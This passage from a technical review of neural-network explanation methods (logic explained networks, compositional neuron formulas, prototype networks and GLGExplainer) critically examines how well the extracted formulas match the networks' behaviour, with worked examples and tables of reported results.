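Barbiero and colleagues also leave some clauses out. They rank the clauses by the number of cases each one covers and add them in that order for as long as the formula's accuracy on separate validation data improves. This keeps out clauses that reflect a few odd cases. But they measure accuracy against the correct answers, not the network's. If the network regularly mistakes some other bird for a lake thrush, a clause that records the mistake makes the formula less accurate, so the procedure tends to drop it.

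### What the formula loses

Rounding can give the same row to two birds that the network classifies differently. For example, two birds might both score 0.85 for the crest, while one scores 0.1 for the red belly and 0.7 for the spotted wings, and the other scores 0.2 and 0.9. Neuron 2 outputs 0.45 for the first bird and 0.55 for the second, so the network rejects the first and accepts the second. Both birds round to (1, 0, 1), so that row appears in the table with both answers, 0 and 1. The formula is true of both birds, so it doesn't match the network's decision on the first.

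Barbiero and colleagues suggest splitting such a concept into finer ones, for example "spotted wings" into "faintly spotted" and "heavily spotted". That would separate the two birds, but each extra concept doubles the number of possible rows, so more of them will be missing from the data.

A missing row counts as a 0, regardless of what the network would output for it. If the photographs had included no females, the formula would be "crest ∧ red belly ∧ ¬spotted wings", even though the network, with the same weights, would still accept females.

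Concepts can also affect the network without appearing in the formula. A concept with a rescaled relevance of 0.45 falls below the cutoff, but the network still receives its score multiplied by 0.45. Birds that differ only in that concept share a row, although the network may treat them differently.

Barbiero and colleagues nevertheless state an equivalence between formula and network:

$$\forall \hat c:\ \phi(\hat c) \leftrightarrow \bar f(\hat c)$$

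Here $\phi$ is the formula, $\bar f$ is the network's rounded answer, and $\hat c$ is a row of rounded scores without the discarded concepts. The equivalence covers only rounded scores. The network accepts a bird whose scores are exactly 1, 0 and 1, as the formula predicts, but it may still reject one whose scores are 0.85, 0.1 and 0.7. The claim also covers every possible row, while the table gives evidence only for the rows that occur. Ciravegna and colleagues explicitly assume that the formulas generalise to unobserved combinations.

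The equivalence is exact when the concepts are 0 or 1 and every combination occurs. Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues (2021), in *PyTorch, Explain! A Python Library for Logic Explained Networks*, train a small network on the four rows of XOR and recover the exact formula (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂) ∨ (x₂ ∧ ¬x₁). Concepts in photographs do not meet these conditions. Some researchers avoid extraction by building networks whose computation is itself a formula.

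### Four case studies

Barbiero and colleagues tested the layer on four tasks:

- predicting from 90 medical features whether an intensive-care patient will recover or die,
- deciding from 82 political indices whether a country is an electoral democracy,
- telling whether a handwritten digit is odd or even, with the ten digits as concepts,
- identifying the 200 bird species of CUB from 108 attributes.

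They compared it with three other methods. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests, and each path through it is a rule. A Bayesian rule list collects frequent patterns in the data, then uses statistics to choose among them. The ψ network, an earlier Logic Explained Network, limits each neuron to a few inputs, so one can write a formula for every neuron and combine the formulas.

The table shows three of the paper's six measures: fidelity, formula accuracy and formula length. Formula accuracy is an F1 score against the correct labels, which is high only if the formula is true of most members of a class and few other cases. Length is the number of concepts in the whole formula, counting repeats.

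| Measure | Task | Entropy-based network | Decision tree | Bayesian rule list | ψ network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Intensive care | 79.1% | – | – | 51.6% |
| | Democracies | 90.9% | – | – | 69.7% |
| | Odd or even | 99.6% | – | – | 65.7% |
| | Birds | 99.9% | – | – | 77.3% |
| Formula accuracy | Intensive care | 66.9% | 69.2% | 70.6% | 49.5% |
| | Democracies | 89.9% | 85.5% | 91.2% | 67.1% |
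| | Odd or even | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 65.6% |
| | Birds | 95.2% | 89.4% | 96.0% | 76.1% |
| Formula length | Intensive care | 3.5 | 66.6 | 57.7 | 20.6 |
| | Democracies | 3.1 | 30.2 | 145.7 | 5.4 |
| | Odd or even | 50.0 | 47.5 | 1,352.3 | 96.9 |
| | Birds | 3.7 | 45.9 | 8.9 | 16.0 |

Trees and rule lists have no fidelity score because their rules are the model, so there is nothing for the rules to disagree with.

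The fourth measure is the accuracy of the model itself. The entropy-based network identified 93.0% of the birds, compared with 93.1% for an ordinary network without concepts and 81.6% for the decision tree. The three models scored 94.5%, 94.5% and 85.6% on democracies and 79.1%, 77.8% and 77.5% in intensive care (in the same order). All three classified at least 99.7% of the digits correctly.

The fifth measure is the time needed to train the model and extract the rules. On the bird data, the entropy-based network took about 3 minutes, the decision tree 8 seconds and the rule list about 3 days.

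The network's main advantage is that its formulas are short. The formulas for birds have fewer than four concepts on average and are nearly as accurate as rule lists more than twice as long. But the rule lists were more accurate on all four tasks, even though they were learned with default settings and Barbiero and colleagues tuned their own network. Someone who only wants accurate rules and can wait for them has little reason to train a network first.

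Fidelity varies a lot. The formula and the network classify one in five intensive care patients differently, which is too many for the formula to explain individual predictions. Ciravegna and colleagues write that formulas from a network built to be interpretable "will perfectly match the classifier predictions", but these results contradict that claim. The ψ network, which has a formula for every neuron, has the lowest fidelity, perhaps partly because rounding errors at each neuron can build up from layer to layer.

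The 99.9% figure for birds also needs careful interpretation. If agreement is counted separately for each of the 200 species, a formula that is always false would still match the network about 99.5% of the time, because the network's answer is almost always "no".

The digit formulas are long because some rows of the truth table never occur in the data. "Even" could be written as "0 or 2 or 4 or 6 or 8", but the extracted formula is more like "0 and not 1 and not 2 …, or 2 and not 0 and not 1 …", with five clauses of ten concepts each. No image is both a 0 and a 1, for example, so rows with both are missing. Missing rows count as false, which prevents the formula from being simplified to the shorter version. Barbiero and colleagues say laypeople can handle at most about nine concepts.

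The formulas for different classes can overlap or leave cases uncovered, because each class has its own layer with its own selection of concepts. In one run, a country was an electoral democracy if it had free and fair elections, elected officials and civil society participation. It was *not* an electoral democracy if it lacked any of these three, or if it lacked equal access to power or an equal distribution of resources. A country with the first three but without equal access satisfies both formulas. In the intensive care example, a younger patient with a stroke and no cancer satisfies neither the formula for recovery nor the one for death. In such cases the network predicts the class with the higher score, but the formulas don't include that comparison.

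Consistency, the sixth measure, is how often the same concepts appear when the model is trained on different parts of the data. It was 100% for the digits but 46% for democracies, 36% for birds and 29% in intensive care. The rule lists reached 73%, 43% and 30% on those last three tasks. A formula that changes with the training data may still describe its own network correctly, but it is weaker evidence about birds or patients, since another network of similar accuracy would have produced a different formula. One formula for the Rhinoceros Auklet is "medium-sized ∧ buff legs", which may be enough to separate it from the other 199 species in the dataset but is not an adequate description of the bird.

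Ciravegna and colleagues also use these networks as surrogates for other classifiers, which adds a second source of error. If the formula matches the surrogate in 95% of cases and the surrogate matches the original classifier in 90%, the formula is guaranteed to match the original in only 85%.

### Formulas for a single neuron

In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) describe what a neuron responds to with formulas that combine labelled concepts, extending network dissection, which used single concepts.

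They took the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and streets. (A convolutional layer records how active each neuron is at each position in the picture.) For each neuron, they marked the pixels with the highest 0.5% of its activations. People had already labelled the pixels of the test pictures with 1,105 concepts, so a formula such as "water OR river" also picks out a set of pixels. The score is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

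$$\text{IoU}(n, L) = \frac{\sum_x \mathbb{1}(M_n(x) \wedge L(x))}{\sum_x \mathbb{1}(M_n(x) \vee L(x))}$$

$M_n(x)$ is true if neuron $n$ is active at pixel $x$, and $L(x)$ is true if the formula holds at $x$. If a neuron is active on 100 pixels and the formula holds on 150, with 50 pixels in both sets, the IoU is 50/200 = 0.25.

There are too many possible formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas use beam search. The search scores each concept on its own and keeps the best ten. It then combines each of these with every other concept using AND, OR and NOT, keeps the best ten of the new formulas, and repeats this step until the formulas reach a chosen length.

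The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%, and allowing more than ten added little. Some increase is expected, because a search that allows ten concepts can still return a formula with one. For one neuron, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The IoU rose to 0.12 with three concepts and 0.17 with ten. The ten-concept formula includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields. The neuron seems to respond to sports grounds in general, so the single label was misleading.

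Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons and judged that 69% responded to a meaningful combination of concepts and 31% to at least some unrelated ones. Some of the meaningful formulas appear to combine unrelated concepts. For example, the pictures show that the neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" responds to vertical rails, for which the dataset has no label. Ten of the neurons had a formula with an exception, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

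These scores are low, though. If the neuron's active area and the formula's area were the same size, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that only 18% of each overlapped the other. Perfect overlap isn't a fair standard, because the activation maps are much coarser than the hand-drawn labels. Even so, for a typical neuron, most of the active area lies outside the formula's area, or most of the formula's area lies outside the active area.

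A good formula for a neuron also doesn't show that the neuron matters. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) objects that the method relates the neuron only to the input, so its effect on the output remains unclear. Mu and Andreas partly answer this objection by choosing neurons in the last hidden layer, where a neuron's weight directly shows its contribution to a class. They also inserted words or image patches that activate particular neurons, and the model's answers changed in predictable ways.

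The second task was deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. One neuron was active when the first sentence contained "man" and the second didn't, among other conditions, and it pushed the model towards "contradiction", which is a crude shortcut. Across this model's neurons, IoU correlated negatively with accuracy on the inputs that activated the neuron (−0.60), whereas in the scene network the correlation was positive (0.31). A neuron may fit a short formula because it has learned something too simple for the task.

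### Optimal searches and open vocabularies

Beam search can miss the best formula. Suppose a neuron is active on exactly the 10 pixels that are both blue and striped, in a dataset with 200 blue and 200 striped pixels. Each concept alone has an IoU of 10/200 = 0.05. "Door" covers 20 pixels, including 3 of the neuron's 10, so its IoU is higher, at 3/27 = 0.11. If the search keeps only the top concept, it keeps "door" and never tries "blue AND striped", which has an IoU of 1. Keeping ten candidates makes such failures rarer but doesn't rule them out. The improved search in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) guarantees the best formula only among those the beam reaches.

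*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes this restriction. With 1,198 concepts and three per formula, there are about 15 billion candidates, so the algorithm avoids scoring most of them. It uses counts of how many pixels each concept shares with the neuron to calculate the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of a partial formula could reach. It then discards every partial formula whose highest possible IoU is below what another formula is certain to reach. The upper limits are never too low, so the best formula is never discarded. On the hardest dataset, the search took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as the original beam search.

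Beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of the neurons in one network, 23% in a second and 39% in a third. The missed formulas mostly involved AND and AND NOT, as expected from the striped example. The gains from finding the optimal formula were small. In the first network, the average IoU rose from 0.073 to 0.077 for the neurons where the two methods differed. Beam search therefore accounts for little of the low overlap. The other possible causes are the limits on concepts and formula length, and the neuron having no simple description.

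The dataset may also lack the combinations of concepts needed to choose between formulas. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset has no pictures of ball pits in dining rooms. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score but includes ball pits in dining rooms. The formulas differ only on this combination, so choosing between them requires new pictures that show it.

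All of these searches need pictures in which someone has outlined every concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) replaces the human annotators with a segmentation model, which outlines whatever the user names. On pictures that people had already labelled, the formulas from the model's labels scored about as well as those from human labels. For each neuron's most active range, the average IoU was 0.079 with the model's labels and 0.070 with the human ones.

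The open vocabulary helps more where no labels exist. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a classifier trained only on birds, for which they had no images with bird features outlined. When they ran it on labelled pictures of rooms and streets, some neurons matched "pool table" (IoU 0.33) and "car" (0.22). These scores are high for the field, but the labels don't explain how the network tells birds apart. With the open vocabulary, the formulas named colours, species and body parts. A hundred participants rated how many of the concepts were relevant to the task on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.5 to 4.3.

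The names still depend on who or what supplies them. For the most active range, the formulas from human and model labels had only 56% of their concepts in common. One neuron was identified as a "CD player" detector with human labels and a "video player" detector with model labels. The meaning of each symbol now also depends on a second network, the segmentation model, which sometimes labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines. Users can correct the vocabulary, but only if they notice a problem. After La Rosa and Gilpin added shop windows to the list, a neuron that had matched "trade name" got a better-fitting formula.

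### From neurons to classes

A formula for a neuron can't replace a formula for a class, or vice versa. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" may describe a neuron well even if the network hardly uses that neuron, and a class formula may match every output without corresponding to anything inside the network. *Learning Interpretable Logic Rules from Deep Vision Models* (Geng, Ye and colleagues, 2025) connects the two levels with a method called VisionLogic. The method turns each neuron in the last hidden layer into a symbol that is true when the neuron's activation passes a threshold. It then collects the combinations of symbols that occur among the training images of a class and joins them with OR, much as in an empirical truth table.

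To find out what a symbol means, researchers cover parts of an image with random noise until the symbol switches from true to false. They also check that the region they found makes the symbol true when the rest of the image is noise. People then compare these regions across many images and name what they have in common. This is better evidence than overlap because it shows that changing the region changes the neuron's activation. The name is still a human judgement.

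The exact formulas fitted the training images but generalised poorly to new ones. Geng and colleagues therefore replaced exact matching with a ranking of the classes by how typical an image's symbols are of each class. For the network ConvNet, the correct class ranked first among ImageNet's 1,000 classes for 67.3% of the images. That figure measures how much information the symbols carry, not the accuracy of a logical formula. For the older ResNet-50, explaining an image takes 9.5 symbols on average and explaining a class takes 567, which is too many to read as a rule.

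## How does a prototype-based explainer build concepts and rules?

Most of the formulas so far depend on concepts that people have already labelled. Bird guides supply such labels for photographs of birds, but nobody has listed the relevant parts of every molecule, so a method for molecules has to learn its concepts as well as its rule. It can do this with prototypes, which are learned points in a network's internal space that each stand for a group of similar cases. Each prototype is shown to people as a typical example from its group.

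### Prototypes in pictures

In 2017, Oscar Li and colleagues proposed a network that classifies a case by its distance to learned prototypes. Chaofan Chen and colleagues followed in 2019 with ProtoPNet, whose prototypes stand for parts of a picture, such as a beak. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) describes how ProtoPNet works. A convolutional network turns a photograph into a grid of positions, each with its own list of numbers. The next layer measures how similar every position is to every prototype and keeps the highest similarity for each prototype. The last layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give a score for each class.

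Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020), in *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, give the formula for the similarity:

$$g = \log\left(\frac{d + 1}{d + \epsilon}\right)$$

Here $d$ is the squared distance between the prototype and the nearest patch of the picture, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A patch at $d = 0.1$ has a similarity of about 2.4, and one at $d = 4$ has 0.22. ProtoPNet learns ten prototypes per class, or 2,000 for the 200 bird species of CUB. During training, it moves each prototype onto the nearest patch of a training photograph, so every prototype is a piece of a real picture.

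The prototype's meaning is still unclear. A patch from a white pelican could stand for the white neck, the orange beak or the beak's shape. Nauta and colleagues therefore changed one property of a picture at a time, such as its colour or texture, and measured how much its similarity to the prototype fell. The network matched one prototype, taken from a Spotted Catbird, to a patch of a different colour because both had a dotted pattern. A person would probably have taken that prototype to stand for something green.

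### From a graph to a formula

Azzolin and colleagues combined prototypes with logic in GLGExplainer (Global Logic-based GNN Explainer). Unlike ProtoPNet, it is post hoc. It explains a graph neural network, called $f$ here.

Their main test case, BAMultiShapes, consists of 1,000 artificial graphs. Each one is a random network with up to three small shapes attached at random positions: a house, a grid and a wheel. A graph belongs to class 1 if it has exactly two of the shapes. With none, one or all three, it belongs to class 0. Suppose a graph has a house and a grid, and $f$ correctly puts it in class 1. GLGExplainer processes it as follows:

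1. A local explainer, an existing program called PGExplainer, gives each edge a weight that estimates how likely it is to matter to $f$'s answer. GLGExplainer sorts the weights from high to low and cuts the list at the first drop of at least 40%. If the weights run 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.35 and so on, it keeps the first three edges. The remaining edges form separate pieces, in this case the house and the grid.
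2. A second, smaller graph neural network $h$ turns each piece into a list of ten numbers, its embedding $e$.
3. GLGExplainer compares $e$ with $m$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$, which are also lists of ten numbers. They start at random values and change during training. For each prototype it computes the ratio $r_i = (\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + 1)/(\lVert e - p_i \rVert^2 + \epsilon)$, the same ratio as in ProtoPNet. It then takes a softmax of the logarithms of these ratios. Because a softmax undoes a logarithm, prototype $i$ simply gets the share $r_i / \sum_j r_j$.
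4. The prototype with the largest share gets a 1 and all the others get a 0, so each piece counts as an example of exactly one concept.
5. To describe the whole graph, GLGExplainer takes the maximum over its pieces. A concept is present if at least one piece belongs to it.
6. A logic network with Barbiero and colleagues' entropy-based layer learns to predict $f$'s answer from these 0s and 1s, and a truth table then gives the formula.

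The table shows invented distances for the example graph, with four prototypes instead of the six that Azzolin and colleagues used. "Mix" means pieces in which two shapes are joined.

| | House | Grid | Wheel | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House piece: squared distance | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| House piece: share | 0.69 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| House piece: assignment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grid piece: squared distance | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
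| Grid piece: share | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Grid piece: assignment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whole graph | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The last row goes into the truth table with the answer 1 and becomes the clause "house ∧ grid ∧ ¬wheel ∧ ¬Mix". The program only has symbols such as $P_3$ and $P_4$, so a person has to look at the pieces in each cluster and name them.

Taking the maximum in step 5 discards the number of pieces of each kind. A molecule with two nitro groups gets the same row as a molecule with one, so no formula can distinguish them, even if $f$ does.

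### The three parts of the loss

GLGExplainer trains $h$, the prototypes and the logic network together, and between them they form a surrogate for $f$. Training minimises

$$L = L_{surr} + \lambda_1 L_{R1} + \lambda_2 L_{R2}$$

The first term measures how badly the surrogate predicts $f$'s answers:

$$L_{surr} = -y(1-q)^{\gamma} \log q - (1-y)\,q^{\gamma} \log(1-q)$$

Here $y$ is $f$'s prediction (0 or 1), $q$ is the probability the surrogate assigns to class 1, and $\gamma$ is 2. If $f$ predicts 1, the loss is 0.001 at $q = 0.9$ and 0.33 at $q = 0.4$. With $\gamma = 0$, which gives the ordinary classification loss, the values would be 0.11 and 0.92. The extra factor therefore concentrates training on the graphs the surrogate gets wrong.

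The other two terms concern distances, and Azzolin and colleagues credit them to Li and colleagues' 2017 paper:

$$L_{R1} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \min_{\bar G \in D} \lVert p_j - h(\bar G) \rVert^2 \qquad L_{R2} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\bar G \in D} \min_{j} \lVert p_j - h(\bar G) \rVert^2$$

$D$ is the set of pieces $\bar G$ from all graphs. $L_{R1}$ is the average squared distance from a prototype to its nearest piece, which discourages prototypes with no real example nearby. $L_{R2}$ is the average squared distance from a piece to its nearest prototype, which discourages pieces that fit no concept. The weights are small ($\lambda_1 = 0.09$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.00099$). Unlike ProtoPNet, GLGExplainer never moves a prototype onto a real example, so the piece people see is only the closest one to the prototype.

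Two pieces end up in the same cluster if that helps the surrogate predict $f$, and no term in the loss rewards grouping pieces that look alike.

### Results on three datasets

Azzolin and colleagues also tested GLGExplainer on two real-world datasets. Mutagenicity contains 4,337 molecules, labelled by whether they cause mutations. Chemists associate mutations with nitro groups and with three or more fused rings. The Hospital Interaction Network (HIN) comes from sensors that recorded face-to-face contacts in a geriatric ward in Lyon over four days in 2010. Each of its 1,760 graphs centres on one doctor or nurse and shows contacts up to three steps away within a five-minute period. The network $f$ receives everyone else's role and predicts whether the central person is a doctor or a nurse.

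The table gives results on test data. Fidelity is the surrogate's agreement with $f$, and accuracy is the formula's agreement with the true labels. Both are averages over five runs. The last column is the accuracy of $f$ itself.

| Dataset | Prototypes | Fidelity | Accuracy | Concept purity | Accuracy of $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAMultiShapes | 6 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mutagenicity | 2 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
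| HIN | 4 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

Only BAMultiShapes tests whether the method can combine concepts. For HIN, Azzolin and colleagues removed every piece that did not include the person at the center of the graph. Since the pieces of a graph don't overlap, at most one remains, so two concepts can't be present together. The resulting formulas, $P_0 \vee P_1 \vee P_3$ for one class and $P_2$ for the other, only assign each cluster to a class.

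The Mutagenicity formula is just as simple. It uses two clusters, "NO2" (the nitro group) and "Others". The formula for mutagenic molecules is (NO2 ∧ Others) ∨ (NO2 ∧ ¬Others), which reduces to "NO2" and leaves out the fused rings. That the method found the nitro group is less surprising than it looks, because Azzolin and colleagues set the local explainer's cutoff for this dataset to the value that best recovered the known motifs.

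Concept purity measures whether a cluster contains one kind of piece. Azzolin and colleagues labelled each piece with the known motif it matched, or with "Others" if it matched none. For a cluster $C_i$,

$$\text{purity}(C_i) = \frac{\text{number of pieces with the most common label}}{|C_i|}$$

A cluster of 80 houses and 20 grids has a purity of 0.8. The table gives the mean purity over clusters in the best run, which can hide an impure cluster. For BAMultiShapes, the standard deviation across the six clusters was 0.24. Five clusters at 0.97 and one at 0.38 would produce about the same mean and deviation, and Azzolin and colleagues attribute the variation to a cluster that mixes shapes.

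The perfect purity score on Mutagenicity is partly an effect of the labels. Every piece that isn't a known motif is labelled "Others", so a cluster of unrelated pieces counts as completely pure. The sampled pieces in that cluster contain different combinations of carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and sulphur. In HIN, the labels can instead make purity too low. They record which kinds of people a piece contains, so a cluster of similar but not identical groups scores low even if the grouping makes sense.

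Purity and fidelity can also come apart. Azzolin and colleagues varied the number of prototypes and measured both on validation data:

| BAMultiShapes | 2 prototypes | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Concept purity | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

With two prototypes, fewer than half of the pieces in an average cluster had the same label, but the surrogate agreed with $f$ on 93% of the graphs. High agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the symbols mean something. Azzolin and colleagues looked for the smallest number of prototypes that did well on both measures, because people find short explanations easier to follow.

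### The graphs with all three shapes

GLGExplainer's formula reproduces a mistake that $f$ makes on BAMultiShapes. Azzolin and colleagues broke down $f$'s accuracy on the training graphs by the shapes they contain. It was at least 98% for six of the eight combinations, 85% for graphs with only a grid, and zero for graphs with all three shapes. Graphs with all three shapes belong to class 0, but $f$ put every one of them in class 1. GLGExplainer also puts its clause for all three shapes in class 1. If the method had merely learned the true labels, that clause would be in class 0.

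This is good, though limited, evidence that the formula follows $f$. Graphs with all three shapes are rare and never occur in the test set, so the test fidelity of 0.96 doesn't reflect the finding. The clause also needs some interpretation, because no clause in the raw formula for class 1 has more than two symbols. Five clauses are pairs drawn from $P_1$, $P_3$, $P_4$ and $P_5$, three combine $P_2$ with $P_1$, $P_3$ or $P_4$, and one is $P_2$ alone.

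The clause for three shapes can only come from a pair such as $P_4 \wedge P_2$, where $P_2$ is the Mix cluster and a person has replaced Mix with the two shapes it contains. If the local explainer returned the house, grid and wheel as three separate pieces, the graph would satisfy no clause for either class.

In an earlier version of the experiment, reported in their extended abstract, Azzolin and colleagues discarded every graph that $f$ misclassified before they trained the explainer. This removed every graph with all three shapes, because $f$ misclassified them all. The formula for class 0 would therefore have lacked a clause for all three shapes in any case, but they took its absence as a sign that GLGExplainer explains $f$ and not just the dataset. The later version keeps the misclassified graphs, which makes it a much better test.

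The clause also doesn't explain why $f$ makes the mistake. Perhaps $f$ adds up the evidence for each shape and outputs class 1 whenever the total passes a cutoff. Two shapes would then be enough to pass it, and a third would only raise the total further.

### What fidelity and accuracy compare

An evaluation can compare four things: the network $f$, the surrogate, the formula and the true labels. The appendix to Azzolin and colleagues' paper defines fidelity as the agreement between the surrogate and $f$, although the main text describes it as the formula's agreement with $f$. Accuracy compares the formula with the true labels, and a graph counts as wrong if it satisfies the formulas of both classes or of neither. So neither measure directly compares the formula with $f$, which is the comparison that matters most to a reader of the formula.

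One can still work out limits. Suppose the formula is right on a share $A$ of the graphs and $f$ is right on a share $N$. Then both are right on at least $A + N - 1$ of them, so they agree at least that often. They can't agree on more than $1 - |A - N|$. Using the test accuracies, this gives:

- 95% to 97% for BAMultiShapes,
- 65% to 93% for Mutagenicity,
- 71% to 99% for HIN.

The formula must therefore agree closely with $f$ on the BAMultiShapes test graphs. We can't tell from the accuracies whether it also does so on the other two datasets.

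Azzolin and colleagues trained GLGExplainer with and without hard assignment, the all-or-nothing choice in step 4. Without it, the surrogate agreed with $f$ about as well, but the formula's accuracy fell to less than half. They suggest that the surrogate had learned to use the exact distances. It could, for example, treat a house with a share of 0.69 differently from one with a share of 0.55, a difference that disappears when the scores become 0s and 1s. With hard assignment, the surrogate and the formula receive the same information, and the formula's accuracy came close to the surrogate's fidelity. A penalty that only encouraged clear-cut shares didn't work as well.

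(Hard assignment creates a difficulty for training, because a tiny change in the weights usually doesn't change which prototype wins. GLGExplainer therefore uses the 0s and 1s to compute its answer and the original shares to decide how to adjust the weights.)

Azzolin and colleagues give another argument that GLGExplainer explains $f$ rather than the labels. They reason that an explanation of the labels would match the labels better than it matches $f$. On the training data, however, GLGExplainer's fidelity to $f$ is higher than its accuracy on the labels for all three datasets: 0.96 against 0.92 for BAMultiShapes, 0.82 against 0.78 for Mutagenicity, and 0.89 against 0.86 for HIN.

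To see how much this shows, assume for the moment that the surrogate and the formula always agree. With two classes, the formula agrees with $f$ when both are right or both are wrong. It agrees with the labels when both are right or when only the formula is right. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{fidelity} - \text{accuracy} = P(\text{both wrong}) - P(\text{only } f \text{ wrong})$$

The difference is positive exactly when the formula repeats more than half of $f$'s mistakes. On BAMultiShapes, $f$ is wrong on 6% of the training graphs and the difference is 4 points, so the formula repeats about five sixths of the mistakes. The same calculation gives about two thirds on Mutagenicity and slightly more on HIN.

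The surrogate and the formulas don't always agree, which weakens these otherwise respectable figures. The surrogate always produces an answer, while the formulas may produce none or two, which lowers their accuracy. If that happened on 4% of the training graphs, it could explain the whole difference in accuracy on any of the datasets. On the test data, the difference is 2 points for Mutagenicity and zero for the other two datasets.

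Repeating $f$'s mistakes isn't conclusive either, because models trained on the same data tend to fail on the same hard cases. A better test would be to train a second GLGExplainer on the true labels and count how many of $f$'s mistakes it repeats. If it repeated about as many as the first, the shared mistakes would be weak evidence about $f$. The clause for three shapes is more convincing than the overall difference because it identifies a specific mistake that the true labels contradict.

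### Mix, Others and the missing NOTs

The Mix cluster contains pieces in which at least two shapes are joined together. Such pieces occur only in graphs that $f$ puts in class 1, so a single cluster for all of them is enough to predict $f$'s answer, and the loss does not reward separating them. But the formula was meant to show that class 1 depends on a combination of shapes, and the clause "$P_2$" hides that combination inside a single symbol. The combination is recognised by $h$ and not by the logic network. In the extreme case, a method like this could learn one cluster for "pieces typical of class 1" and produce the formula "class 1 ⟺ $P_1$", which would have high fidelity but would not explain anything.

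Whether a graph has a Mix piece also depends on how the local explainer divides it. If the explainer extracts a house and a grid as two pieces, the clause is "house ∧ grid", but if it extracts them as one piece, the clause is "Mix", so the two clauses may describe the same kind of graph.

A variant of the experiment shows the local explainer's influence more clearly. Azzolin and colleagues added a third class, with a house and a ring of six nodes, and used eight prototypes. One cluster contained about 20 pieces, each only the outer border of a grid, and the formula for class 1 included that cluster as a separate clause. PGExplainer had kept the border and dropped the grid's interior along with the other shape in the graph. Azzolin and colleagues consider this useful because the formula exposed a bias in the local explainer. But someone who reads only the formula would conclude that $f$ relies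 on borders, and the fidelity score of 0.97 would not alert them to the explainer's bias.

"Others" is a less informative symbol than "NO2". The formula for harmless molecules is "Others ∧ ¬NO2". Every piece belongs to one of the two clusters, so for any molecule with at least one piece, the formula means "no nitro group" and doesn't identify anything that makes the molecule harmless. If $f$ also relied on fused rings, pieces with rings would fall into "Others" together with fragments that $f$ ignores, and the formula wouldn't distinguish between them.

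Azzolin and colleagues make their formulas shorter by leaving out every NOT. A concept that doesn't appear in a clause is supposed to be absent from the graph. This convention is easy to forget, and the formulas mean something else without it. The formula for class 0 of BAMultiShapes is

$$P_0 \vee P_3 \vee P_1 \vee P_4 \vee P_5$$

On an ordinary reading, a graph that contains both $P_3$ and $P_4$ satisfies the clause "$P_3$". It also satisfies the formula for class 1, which has the clause $P_3 \wedge P_4$. "$P_3$" means "$P_3$ and nothing else" only when the NOTs are restored, and the graph then belongs only to class 1.

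Leaving out the NOTs also hides a problem with renaming Mix. The full clause for the example graph is "house ∧ grid ∧ ¬wheel ∧ ¬Mix". If Mix means "two of the shapes are present", the clause can never be true, because it requires a house and a grid but forbids any two shapes. The clause makes sense only if ¬Mix means "the local explainer did not return two shapes in one piece", and a reader would not guess from "house ∧ grid" that the rule includes a condition on the explainer.

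These difficulties matter because users have to read the formula through its examples. *LogicXGNN* (Geng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) later scored GLGExplainer that way and measured a fidelity of only 31% on BAMultiShapes and 39% on Mutagenicity.

Other methods avoid some of GLGExplainer's intermediate steps. *GraphTrail* builds formulas without a local explainer, so its symbols don't depend on where an explainer cuts the graph. Su, Duta and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Hypergraph Neural Networks*, find concepts by clustering the activations of the network being explained, though they don't combine them into formulas. GLGExplainer instead clusters the embeddings of $h$, a network that Azzolin and colleagues trained for the purpose. Its concepts therefore show which pieces are interchangeable for predicting $f$'s outputs, but $f$ may represent those pieces differently.

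## Do people reason with prototypes and logical rules?

Researchers often justify explanations made of prototypes and formulas by appealing to the way people think. Yeh and colleagues, for example, write that human reasoning often involves "concept-based thinking", in which people group similar cases together. The full argument for methods like GLGExplainer has four premises:

- people explain things in terms of concepts,
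- they organise those concepts around prototypes,
- they combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT,
- they prefer short rules.

An explanation can be useful even if it doesn't resemble human thought. Most people can learn to read a tax table, for example, even though they don't think that way. But a prototype-based explanation shows a typical case and leaves readers to work out which other cases belong with it, so it misleads them unless they generalise from the example roughly as the network does.

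### What people can say about their own categories

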